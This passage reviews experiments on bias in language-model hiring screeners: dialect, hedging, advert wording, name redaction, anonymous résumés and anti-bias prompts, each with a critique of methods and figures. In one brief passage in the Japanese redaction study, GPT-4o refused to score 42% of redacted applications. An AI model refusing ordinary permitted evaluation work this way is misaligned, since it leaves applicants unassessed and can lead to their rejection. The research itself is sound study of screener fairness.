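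Kondapally and colleagues then added a line telling the model which dialect each tweet was in. They report that this made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more positive about African Americans when race was explicit. The conflict is limited, because the label widened the gaps mainly in side-by-side ratings, and for only two of the three models, DeepSeek and the small GPT-4. When Llama and DeepSeek rated tweets alone, the label reduced the gaps.

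The two teams also meant different things by "overt". Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White", so the model had no dialect to react to. Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweets and named the dialect, but avoided naming the speaker's race. Developers have put a lot of effort into preventing hostile statements about Black people, and probably much less into preventing ones about a named dialect. In the German experiment, naming the dialect also produced more bias than using it, which supports this explanation.

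The studies also differed in their questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked the models what the speaker was like, while Kondapally and colleagues asked them to rate the tweet's content. The largest gaps included those in sophistication, articulation and coherence, and a low sophistication score may partly reflect a tweet's informal style. A low articulation score does not necessarily mean that the model would describe the author as lazy, but an employer who reads the score may not make that distinction. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models the tweets with no label, with a dialect label and with a race label, and asking about both the speaker and the text.

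Stating an identity and signalling it through dialect can have opposite effects in other tasks too. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models and found that the models refused more often when users said they were Black. The models refused almost no requests written in African American English or Singaporean English, and their answers to those requests were slightly closer to the reference text but more negative in tone. These results concern the help users receive, not how a model would rate an applicant, but they suggest that testing with explicit labels is a poor substitute for testing with dialect.

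### Hedged answers in simulated interviews

Experiments with interview answers are closer to hiring. The benchmark in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* has 100 questions, mostly for software engineers, each with a confident and a hedged answer. For each simulated interview, the researchers drew ten questions at random and had a model score the answers from 1 to 5. They ran 20 interviews in each style with seven models.

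Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. The researchers call this a 25.6% reduction, but the hedged average is about 20% lower than the confident one; 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident average is. Their code set 3.0 as the score needed to advance, which falls between the two averages. DeepSeek's small model had the smallest gap, at 0.41 points, and Llama-3.3-70B had the largest, at 1.30. The paper gives Phi-4's gap as both 1.03 and 0.53, but only the smaller figure fits the overall average. Llama-3.3-70B's written explanations included praise for clarity in 8 of 11 confident interviews and none of the hedged ones.

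Differences in content may explain some of the gap, despite the manual checks. Asked how they balance several projects, the confident candidate mentions task management tools and the hedged candidate doesn't. An interviewer could reasonably prefer the confident answer for that reason alone. The models' evaluations cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. The researchers take the similarity of these figures as evidence that the content was equivalent, but the figures are also consistent with the hedged answers being slightly less specific.

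This penalty may also have little effect on women as a group. The researchers cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32, a difference of about one hedge in 500 words of answers. The benchmark compares answers that hedge with answers that don't, which is a much larger contrast than that between the average woman and the average man. Although it is good evidence that these models penalise hedging, it is weak evidence that the penalty creates a large gap between men and women.

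The researchers ran a second test with answers that left out articles such as "the" and "a", as some speakers of Korean and Slavic languages do in English. Leaving out articles made a statistically significant difference for four of the seven models. The paper gives only *p*-values for this test, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Indian and British interviews

Artificial pairs give researchers more control but are less realistic. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) chose realism over control. They recorded job seekers in India and the UK answering five questions each, transcribed the recordings automatically, and removed names and places. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts on five-point scales.

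Both models rated the UK transcripts higher on hireability, overall impression and storytelling. After Rao and colleagues used regression to adjust for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, hedging and assertive words, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. They interpret this as a possible preference for Western ways of speaking.

The gap has other possible explanations. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group was 30 or older, and people with more work experience usually have better stories to tell. The UK participants were also native English speakers. The transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although most of the errors the researchers found were in names, which they removed. They had no independent measure of how good the answers were. The gap therefore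 justifies further investigation, but it can't yet be taken as a measure of bias against Indian English.

Hedging had no significant effect on the scores in this sample, which suggests that the large penalty in the benchmark might be hard to find among real applicants. The result doesn't refute the benchmark, because natural speakers may differ only slightly in how much they hedge, and those who hedge more may also differ in other ways.

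Rao and colleagues also put names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different combinations of gender, caste and region. GPT-4o's scores showed no reliable effect of any of these. An employer who relied on a name-swap audit would have missed the much larger gap between Indian and UK transcripts. The result for caste may not apply to other tasks, since *Can AI Judge You?* cites another experiment in which models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names.

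### The wording of the job advert

The employer's language can also affect the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advert and kept the candidate the same. They prompted six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to act as a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to the candidate. The profile stated the candidate's sex or race and almost nothing else.

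Women scored an average of 6.72 for jobs whose adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for jobs whose adverts used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women in competitive jobs, but women scored only 0.13 points lower than men for those jobs, and 0.42 points higher for the cooperative ones. One could equally say that the models steered women towards cooperative work.

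For race, the researchers compared adverts that stressed equal opportunity with adverts that listed desired qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. They also had the models play job seekers and rate their interest in each advert.

| Race stated in the prompt | Recruiter's score, inclusive advert | Recruiter's score, "cultural fit" advert | Drop in job seeker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
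| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 0.68 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.08 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.25 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | 1.60 |
| Not specified | not tested | not tested | 0.73 |

The recruiter's score fell most for Black candidates, but only because it started so high. With the "cultural fit" adverts, Black candidates still scored slightly above White ones on average. But Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with those adverts.

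The last row is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect. When the prompt didn't mention race, the "cultural fit" wording reduced the job seeker's interest by 0.73 points. When the prompt labeled the job seeker as Black, the drop was 1.60 points, so the label accounted for the other 0.87. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the explicit label is the main cause of the differences between groups. The figures fit this conclusion, but they ran this test only with the model as job seeker. They also never varied the candidate's own language, so the ablation can't show whether a screener would react to dialect as it does to a label. The near-empty profiles probably exaggerated the label's effect too, because they gave the model little other information.

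### From tweets and interviews to resumes

Applicants have few opportunities to use dialect in a resume. Many of the grammatical features that Hofmann and colleagues tested, such as the habitual *be* and the omission of *is*, appear in full present-tense sentences. A typical resume line, such as "Managed a team of five", would look the same in either dialect. Applicants also edit their resumes, often with help. Since stereotypes grew stronger as the number of dialect features increased, the effect should be much weaker for a resume than for a tweet. Cover letters, written answers on application forms and recorded interviews carry more risk.

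A resume also gives the screener more relevant information, such as ten years of nursing experience, whereas a model given only someone's tweets must rely on stereotypes or guess at random. This may reduce the effect of dialect without removing it entirely. In a loan experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in formal language, even with the same income, debts and credit score. Only 2.4% of its explanations mentioned the tone, so an employer could not rely on a screener's explanations to reveal a similar preference.

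Some sensitivity to language is legitimate, since an employer hiring a technical writer has good reason to care how an application is written. A general screener may also score writing on purpose. The criteria in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening resumes in Japan, include clear and concise writing and a consistent style that doesn't mix written and spoken forms. For a warehouse job, the same criteria could exclude people who would do the work well.

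Writing can also be clear without being in standard dialect. "I be closing the store on weekends" is clear, and to a reader who knows the dialect, the habitual *be* makes it more precise than the standard "I am closing". An employer who needs formal Standard English can reasonably test for it, preferably with a task like those in the job, but that requirement doesn't justify using a screener that infers laziness or low intelligence from dialect.

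No published experiment seems to vary dialect inside otherwise identical resumes. The nearest evidence concerns other features of the text. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, report that Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between applicants when the same qualifications were presented differently. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that changing only the listed languages affected which resumes won. Chen and Xiao's result makes dialect bias harder to study, because a model that often reverses its choices after harmless rewording will do so after a change of dialect too, even if it has no bias against the dialect.

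A direct test would need native speakers to write the free-text parts of each application in both dialects, with the same facts in each. It would also need a second Standard English version with about as many changes, to control for score changes that any rewording might cause. Running the test for jobs that require formal writing and jobs that don't could show whether the screener applies the same penalty to both.

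## Tests of removing names and other identifying details

Redaction aims to prevent a model from reacting to names and other identifying details by removing them before screening. Software extracts the text of each resume, finds these details, deletes them or replaces them with placeholders, and passes the rest to the model. The employer keeps a key that links each redacted resume to its applicant, so that a recruiter can contact those who advance. Redaction can be used with any model, including those an employer can use only through a supplier's interface.

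When a resume puts details in labeled fields, a simple rule can delete whatever follows "Name" or "Nationality". Names inside sentences are harder to find, and usually require a second model that labels each word as identifying or harmless. Other clues have no field or fixed wording. "Cooked for the temple's food drive" names nobody, but it suggests a religion and perhaps an ethnicity, and software can't remove the clue without rewriting or deleting the sentence. Some clues are too subtle for a person to notice. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) could still recover gender from AI-written German resumes after removing names and gendered word endings.

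### How weak clues combine

A single hobby reveals little about a person, but several clues together can reveal a lot. Suppose that half of all applicants are women, and that a certain hobby is twice as common among them as among men. Someone who lists it is a woman with a probability of two in three. Each further clue multiplies the odds:

odds after all clues = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

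where each ratio is how much more common that clue is among women than among men. Four clues with a ratio of 2 turn odds of 1 to 1 into 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The formula assumes that the clues are independent within each sex. Real ones overlap, since a member of a netball team is also likely to list sport as a hobby, so four real clues would usually reveal somewhat less. Still, an employer who checks a resume line by line and keeps everything that seems harmless may leave enough to identify the applicant's sex.

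### 4,100 resumes without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested how much bias remains after redaction. They collected 100 real job descriptions from Singapore, five for each of twenty occupations, and excluded any that specified an ethnicity or language. One of Google's models wrote a resume for each job, with small weaknesses such as slightly too little experience, so that scores had room to rise as well as fall.

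The researchers then added a section headed "Additional Information", which listed languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two sexes, with five versions for each combination. With the original, which had no such section, there were 41 resumes per job and 4,100 in all. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building custom PCs. One for a Malay woman listed Malay, the Red Crescent Youth, serving meals at youth programmes and caring for younger siblings.

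The researchers first asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of resumes labelled Malay, for example, that really have Malay markers) with recall (the share of resumes with Malay markers that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models' scores, averaged over the groups, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex, where 1 is perfect. The prompt told the models to guess from stereotypes and gave an example, so these figures measure what models can infer when asked. A screener may not make the same inference without being asked.

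To find out which markers mattered, the researchers removed them one type at a time, always in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash had these results:

| Markers left in the resume | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
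| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The right-hand column shows how weak clues add up. Languages didn't help the model predict sex, but each of the other types improved its predictions. Languages alone were enough to predict ethnicity. The ethnicity score fell to 0.13 when the researchers deleted languages, but they had already deleted everything else, so the fall doesn't show that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting languages alone. Guessing the same ethnicity for everyone would score about 0.10.

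*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models can infer an applicant's background when the resume lists English as the only language. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 such resumes for professional jobs in Sydney. Apart from some unmarked controls, the resumes suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background only through sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were subtle, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% depending on the model. Deleting languages from a resume is therefore not enough to hide an applicant's background, at least for applicants who write openly about their communities.

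### Gaps between groups and departures from equal treatment

A model may be able to infer an applicant's ethnicity without this affecting how it rates the resume. Tan and colleagues tested for such an effect in eighteen models, using two settings. In the side-by-side setting, the model compared each resume that had the extra section with the version without it, in both orders, and could declare a tie. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model unaffected by the markers would give every group an average score of 0.5.

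In the shortlisting setting, the model scored the 41 resumes for each job separately, from 1 to 100. The *top-score rate* is the share of jobs for which at least one of a group's resumes received the highest score. Since all 41 candidates had the same job-related qualifications, they should all have tied, which would give every group a rate of 100%.

The researchers summarised each model with two measures. *Disparity* is the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. *Deviation from ideal* is how far the average across groups is from the ideal value of 0.5 or 100%, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If all eight groups won 60% of their comparisons, the disparity would be zero but the deviation would be 0.2, because the model would prefer resumes with the extra section, whichever group that section suggested.

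Average disparity was nearly the same in both settings, at 0.065 side by side and 0.063 in shortlisting, but average deviation was 0.201 side by side and 0.702 in shortlisting. A deviation of 0.702 means that the average group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs. This measure is very strict. If one resume scores 86 and the other forty score 85, all forty have missed the top score. Large deviation with small disparity probably comes from unstable scoring or a reaction to the extra details themselves, with only a slight preference among groups.

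A small gap between groups can still matter when few candidates get the top score. Qwen3-8B had an average top-score rate of 11.1%, with a gap of 3.6 points between the best and worst groups. The worst group's rate was therefore at most about 75% of the best group's, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Mistral Small had a larger gap of 8.5 points, but its average rate was 67.2%, so its worst group's rate was at least 87% of the best group's, which would pass.

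The team also tested whether models became fairer when they had to explain each decision in two or three sentences. On average, both measures got slightly worse in both settings; disparity, for example, rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in the side-by-side setting. Depending on the setting and the measure, six to nine of the eighteen models improved and the rest got worse. The most uneven split was six better and twelve worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. An employer can't rely on explanations to reduce bias, though the results are too mixed to show that explanations generally increase it.

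### Who ranked highest, and why

Chinese men ranked highest of the eight groups in both settings, with an average rank of 1.32 in the side-by-side setting and 2.25 in shortlisting. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. Malay and Indian women ranked lowest overall because of their shortlisting results. In the side-by-side setting, they ranked above Malay and Indian men.

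The researchers attribute these differences to demographic associations. Another possible cause is that some groups' lists of markers included more impressive activities than others. The table below counts the activities that mention a leadership post or a rank, such as team captain, club president or cadet sergeant. The win rates are averages over all jobs, calculated from the published figures.

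| Markers | Activities with a leadership post or rank | Average win rate, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 of 10 | 63% |
| Caucasian | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| Malay | 0 of 10 | 59% |
| Indian | 1 of 10 | 58% |

Four groups are too few to show that leadership caused the ranking, but a recruiter could reasonably prefer a team captain to an ordinary member. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that activities may signal skills, but reply that the ethnic groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. This is a good answer to the suggestion that robotics clubs help only in technical jobs, but it doesn't rule out an effect of leadership, which is useful in all three kinds of occupation.

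They also ran a test that isolated languages by deleting everything else from the extra section. The version with Chinese-associated languages still won most often with all four models. The difference between the best and worst language groups was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and between 0.8 and 5.1 for the other three. Leadership can't explain these results, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin may be useful at work even when the advert doesn't ask for it. GPT-5 mini seems to have ranked resumes higher for listing any second language, since even the language group that won least often beat the version with no languages about 76% of the time.

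The baseline is also a problem. Tan and colleagues reasonably left out the whole section because almost any hobby has some social association, but a win against a resume with a missing section may only mean that the model prefers a complete one. Chen and Xiao used a similar baseline but also tested a section with no ethnic markers. When models had to choose, they preferred this unmarked section to a missing one 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% to 63.4% for sections with ethnic markers. Most of the advantage therefore came from having the section at all.

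Chen and Xiao found that allowing ties mattered even more. When the models had to choose, the ratio of selection rates relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. The researchers call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is a little too strong because an employer with one interview slot can't act on a tie. But models that had to choose mostly picked the first resume, so an applicant's place in the file would have mattered more than their background.

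When the same models scored resumes individually, any common effect of background was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Models can evidently infer a background and make almost no use of it. The Sydney candidates were also so strong that most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a slight preference to change a decision. The tie option doesn't explain the Singapore results, because the models there had it too. The two teams used different models, jobs and markers, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

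The Singapore markers are also deliberate stereotypes, and few real applicants would have such a consistent set. When 32 professionals in Singapore reviewed a sample, they rated 88.8% of the resumes as realistic, and none mistook one ethnicity for another after seeing all the markers. This confirms that local readers recognise the markers, but the review didn't measure how often real resumes contain such strong ones. The experiment therefore can't establish a rate of discrimination against anonymised applicants.

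### A privacy filter in Japan

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared name redaction with an instruction to ignore gender. They took 60 anonymised American resumes, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had a model rewrite them in Japanese as *rirekisho*, Japan's standard resume format. Each fictitious candidate applied for a high-status and a low-status job under twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato.

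Five models scored the applications from 1 to 10 in three conditions: with the name visible, with the name visible and the added instruction, and with a placeholder instead of the name. This required 43,200 calls (60 resumes × 2 jobs × 24 names × 5 models × 3 conditions).

With names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. GPT-4o had the largest standardised effect, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the models to disregard names and gender completely, the average gap was 0.14 points. This reduction could be due to chance, though they tried only one wording of the instruction.

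The redaction test used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model that labels personal details in text. The filter found every candidate's name, and the gap between men and women disappeared. It had to disappear, because the resumes differed only in the names, and the screener received identical prompts once these were removed. The test confirms that the filter can find Japanese names, but it doesn't show how redaction would affect real resumes, in which men and women may also differ in their clubs, phrasing or career breaks.

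Redaction removed the models' systematic preference for women, mainly by lowering the women's scores. The men's scores hardly changed. Even at temperature zero, the models gave different scores to identical redacted prompts 17% of the time. These random differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average gap between men and women.

GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter, and they excluded GPT-4o from the redaction results because the refusals may not have been random. An employer using GPT-4o with this placeholder would have received no assessment of those applicants, and software that treated a missing score as a low one would have rejected them. A candidate number might work better as a placeholder, but the researchers did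 not test one.

### Anonymous applications with human recruiters

In 2009 and 2010, the French public employment agency tested anonymous resumes with firms that had more than 50 employees. Its staff chose suitable candidates for each vacancy. A random draw then determined whether the firm received ordinary resumes or versions without name, sex, age, address and marital status. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the resumes were anonymous.

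J-PAL, a research network to which the three economists belong, summarizes the results in *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*. With ordinary resumes, firms interviewed majority candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points higher than minority candidates. With anonymous resumes, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The government abandoned its plan for compulsory anonymous resumes in 2015, partly because of these results.

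Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the firms that volunteered were unusually willing to interview minority candidates, and anonymity prevented them from acting on this preference. Second, anonymity removed the context for weaknesses in a resume. A recruiter might excuse a gap in employment if the applicant had grown up in a poor neighbourhood or immigrated, but a recruiter reading an anonymous resume saw only the gap. Such gaps were more common among the minority candidates.

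A compulsory scheme in Helsinki had the opposite result. The city anonymised applications for thirteen job titles from February to December 2020. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) compared these jobs with other city jobs, before and during the pilot. Before it, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding first names received interviews, against 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the first group's chance of an interview by about 5 percentage points relative to the other applicants, enough to close the gap, and had a similar effect on hiring. It had no clear effect on women's chances relative to men's.

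The Helsinki evidence is encouraging but limited. The pilot covered 2,773 applicants and 62 hires. If about 7% of the applicants had foreign-sounding names, as in the full sample, an effect of 5 percentage points is roughly ten people. The researchers could confirm for only 44 of the 99 vacancies that the city had anonymised the applications. The true effect of anonymity could be larger than their estimate, or something else about the selected jobs could have contributed to the result.

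Anonymity can also affect who applies. In Helsinki, the share of women among applicants rose by about 6 percentage points when adverts announced an anonymous process, while the share with foreign-sounding names, if anything, fell. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which hiding sex and age made people who didn't fit the stereotype for a technical task more willing to apply. Audits with fictitious resumes can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide who applies.

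The French and Finnish results are compatible if the effect of anonymity depends on what recruiters would otherwise have done. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in seven countries, concludes that anonymous applications reduce discrimination only where it is already high, and may only postpone it until the interview. Kanninen and colleagues describe a Swedish trial consistent with such a delay, in which immigrants got more interviews but not more jobs. Where recruiters do discriminate, hiding more than the name can help. Quartz's *Minorities in the US who whiten job resumes get more interviews* reports that companies were more than twice as likely to call minority applicants who had deleted references to their race than those who had not.

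Likewise, if a language model penalises a group because of its names, redaction should help that group. Many recent models slightly favour women, however, and redaction then lowers women's results, as it did in the Japanese experiment. Equal treatment requires this, but an employer who introduced redaction to interview more women might interview fewer. Auditing the screener with names visible can help predict the effect of redaction.

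### When a clue is also a qualification

Unlike a name, a language or college on a resume can be a qualification as well as a cue to ethnicity or race, so deleting it can remove information about ability. Applicants with little work experience probably lose the most from deletion, because less remains on their resumes. For someone who has never had a paid job, for example, volunteering may be the best evidence of responsibility.

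Helsinki's pilot provides some evidence on whether hiding these details leads to worse hires. Managers chose whom to interview without seeing applicants' languages or educational institutions. The people they hired stayed about as long as other new employees and earned about the same, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out meaningfully worse outcomes. The pilot also left out nursing and other jobs that the city struggled to fill, and managers saw the full applications before making their final choice. An employer whose software automatically rejects most applicants would have no such chance to review the full applications of those rejected.

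Rewriting identifying details can preserve more useful information than deleting them. If a job requires Malay, the software can replace the list of languages with a statement that the applicant meets the requirement, and for other jobs it can delete the list. It can change "president of the Chinese Chess Club" to "president of a student club", which keeps the evidence of leadership and hides the ethnicity. But another model would have to interpret each line, and it could make mistakes or describe some groups' activities more generously than others'. If the required language is rare, the statement that an applicant meets the requirement is also a strong clue to the applicant's background.

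None of these experiments compared rewriting with deletion, or measured how much redaction lowers criterion validity, the rate at which a screener picks the better-qualified applicant. An employer could test both by choosing pairs of applicants in which one is better qualified, then giving the screener the full, rewritten and deleted versions of each pair's resumes. In some pairs, the better applicant's advantage should be a language or voluntary work, because redaction is most likely to cause mistakes there.

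## Tests of telling the model to ignore demographics

An employer can tell the model to ignore demographic details instead of deleting them from the resume. An anti-bias prompt is usually a sentence or two placed before or after the resume. Some cite the law, some stress how much the employer cares about fairness, and some ask the model to think about bias before it decides. Adding a prompt takes almost no effort and, like redaction, can be used with any model, but it keeps useful details, such as fluent Spanish, that redaction would remove. In early tests, these instructions worked well.

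### Seventy decisions by Claude 2.0

Much of the confidence in anti-bias prompts comes from an experiment with a 2023 model. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a model write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a job offer, with "yes" always the good outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, making 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes".

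They compared groups in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

score for an attribute = average log-odds with that attribute − average log-odds with the baseline attribute

Each score is a difference in log-odds from the baseline, a white man aged 60. If he has a 50% chance of a "yes", a candidate with a score of 1 has a 73% chance. Log-odds are useful when most answers are "yes", because the same score produces a smaller percentage-point gap as the baseline nears 100%. A score of 0.15 is a gap of 3.7 points at a baseline of 50%, but only 0.7 points at 95%.

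Tamkin and colleagues found that, without an instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. They then appended statements to the questions. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination is illegal and a request to decide as if the person's protected characteristics had been redacted. With either one, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, and the answers correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

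The high correlation suggests that the instructions kept the overall pattern of decisions, but it can't rule out a general shift, because it would still be perfect if an instruction lowered every applicant's chance of success by the same amount. The questions were also easy cases for these instructions. Each was about a paragraph long, and in the main test it stated the person's race and gender outright, so it was clear what the model should ignore. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as resumes might give different results.

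Another reason the same questions may now be too easy is that some models show very little bias for an instruction to remove. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models" on them. These models return a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on it directly. With no anti-bias prompt, five of the six significantly favoured women, but by at most 1.5 percentage points.

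### Adding details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They took 120 real resumes from information technology, dropped nine very long ones, and signalled race and sex with names and pronouns. Each model had to say whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

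- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a statement from Tamkin and colleagues that it is "really really important" not to discriminate, either for or against disadvantaged groups;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as treating an arbitrary requirement as essential;
- a long statement of principles, which warns that a screener may favour one group even with good intentions.

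In the plain version of the test, race made little difference. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and several paragraphs about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the results for Meta when models answered only "yes" or "no". The figures are percentage points in favour of Black applicants, and the plain column shows the average across the four instructions.

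| Model | Plain prompt | Meta, legal reminder | Meta, "really important" | Meta, hidden assumptions | Meta, long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
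| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

Averaged over the instructions, Mistral's gap rose from about 2 points to more than 11, and the gaps for the three commercial models reached between 6 and 9 points. Women also had an advantage over men, though it was usually smaller.

No wording was best for every model. The "really important" statement produced Mistral's smallest gap and one of Gemini's largest. The average gap across the seven models was largest, at 8.5 points, with the long statement, even though it describes this bias and rejects it. An employer therefore can't choose an instruction by how clear or thorough it seems.

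The results show that a substantial gap can remain even when the model is told to ignore demographics. Every run included such an instruction, so the experiment can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the bias, had no effect or made it worse.

Part of the increase arises because a gap in percentage points has less room to grow when a model accepts most applicants. Mistral accepted about 87% of applicants in the plain version but only 40% with Meta's details. Its race gap grew sixfold in percentage points but only about threefold in log-odds, from about 0.17 to 0.49. Acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma-3 12B went from slightly favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones by 10 points, and a high acceptance rate can shrink a gap but not reverse it.

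The language about diversity on Meta's careers page is an obvious possible cause of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted the page's section on accessibility and engagement, where most of this language appeared, and the commercial models' gaps stayed about the same. But the remaining text still contained principles such as "Serve everyone", and the pages from the other two companies, General Motors and Palantir, also mentioned inclusion or varied backgrounds. A stricter test would use a culture page of the same length with no such language.

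The company's name and location are probably not enough to produce such gaps. Gao and colleagues gave their models both, without an anti-bias prompt, and the later models had race gaps of at most about 3 points. The short profiles and entry-level jobs in that audit could also explain the difference. The experiment with Meta's details is less realistic in one respect, because its prompts contained a lot about the company's culture and almost nothing about the duties of the job, so the models had to judge fit on vague grounds.

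The instructions also had limited success when race was signalled less directly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured alumni of the Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but telling the models to ignore race did not make them treat the two groups of alumni equally.

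### Asking for reasons and being selective

Karvonen and Marks also had the commercial models write one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, and in some runs added a rule to accept only about the top 10% of applicants. They report that reasoning removed the race gap and that the rule brought it back. The published acceptance rates support this for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. All results below use Meta's details and are averaged over the four instructions.

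| Model and format | White accepted | Black accepted | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes or no only | 45% | 53% | 8.4 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87% | 87% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning and top 10% | 43% | 51% | 7.2 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no only | 56% | 63% | 6.6 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 78% | 82% | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and top 10% | 18% | 22% | 4.6 | 0.29 |

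GPT-4o's preference hardly changed when measured in log-odds. Reasoning made it accept more applicants of both races, which left less room for a gap between their acceptance rates. The comparison is less reliable for Claude because the yes-or-no runs used Claude 4 Sonnet and the reasoning runs used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The selectivity rule matters because real employers have few interviews to offer. With both this rule and the instruction about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. The ratio of 0.5 is far below the four-fifths threshold.

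Asking a model for reasons can make it stricter. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. They found that asking for reasons reduced the hiring rate by 15% to 40%, depending on the rest of the prompt, but did not consistently reduce the difference between men and women. In the Singapore experiment described in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, it slightly increased the average disparity. Asking for reasons therefore does not reliably make a screener fairer, and an employer who does so should expect the number of accepted applicants to change as well.

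### Stated reasons as evidence of fairness

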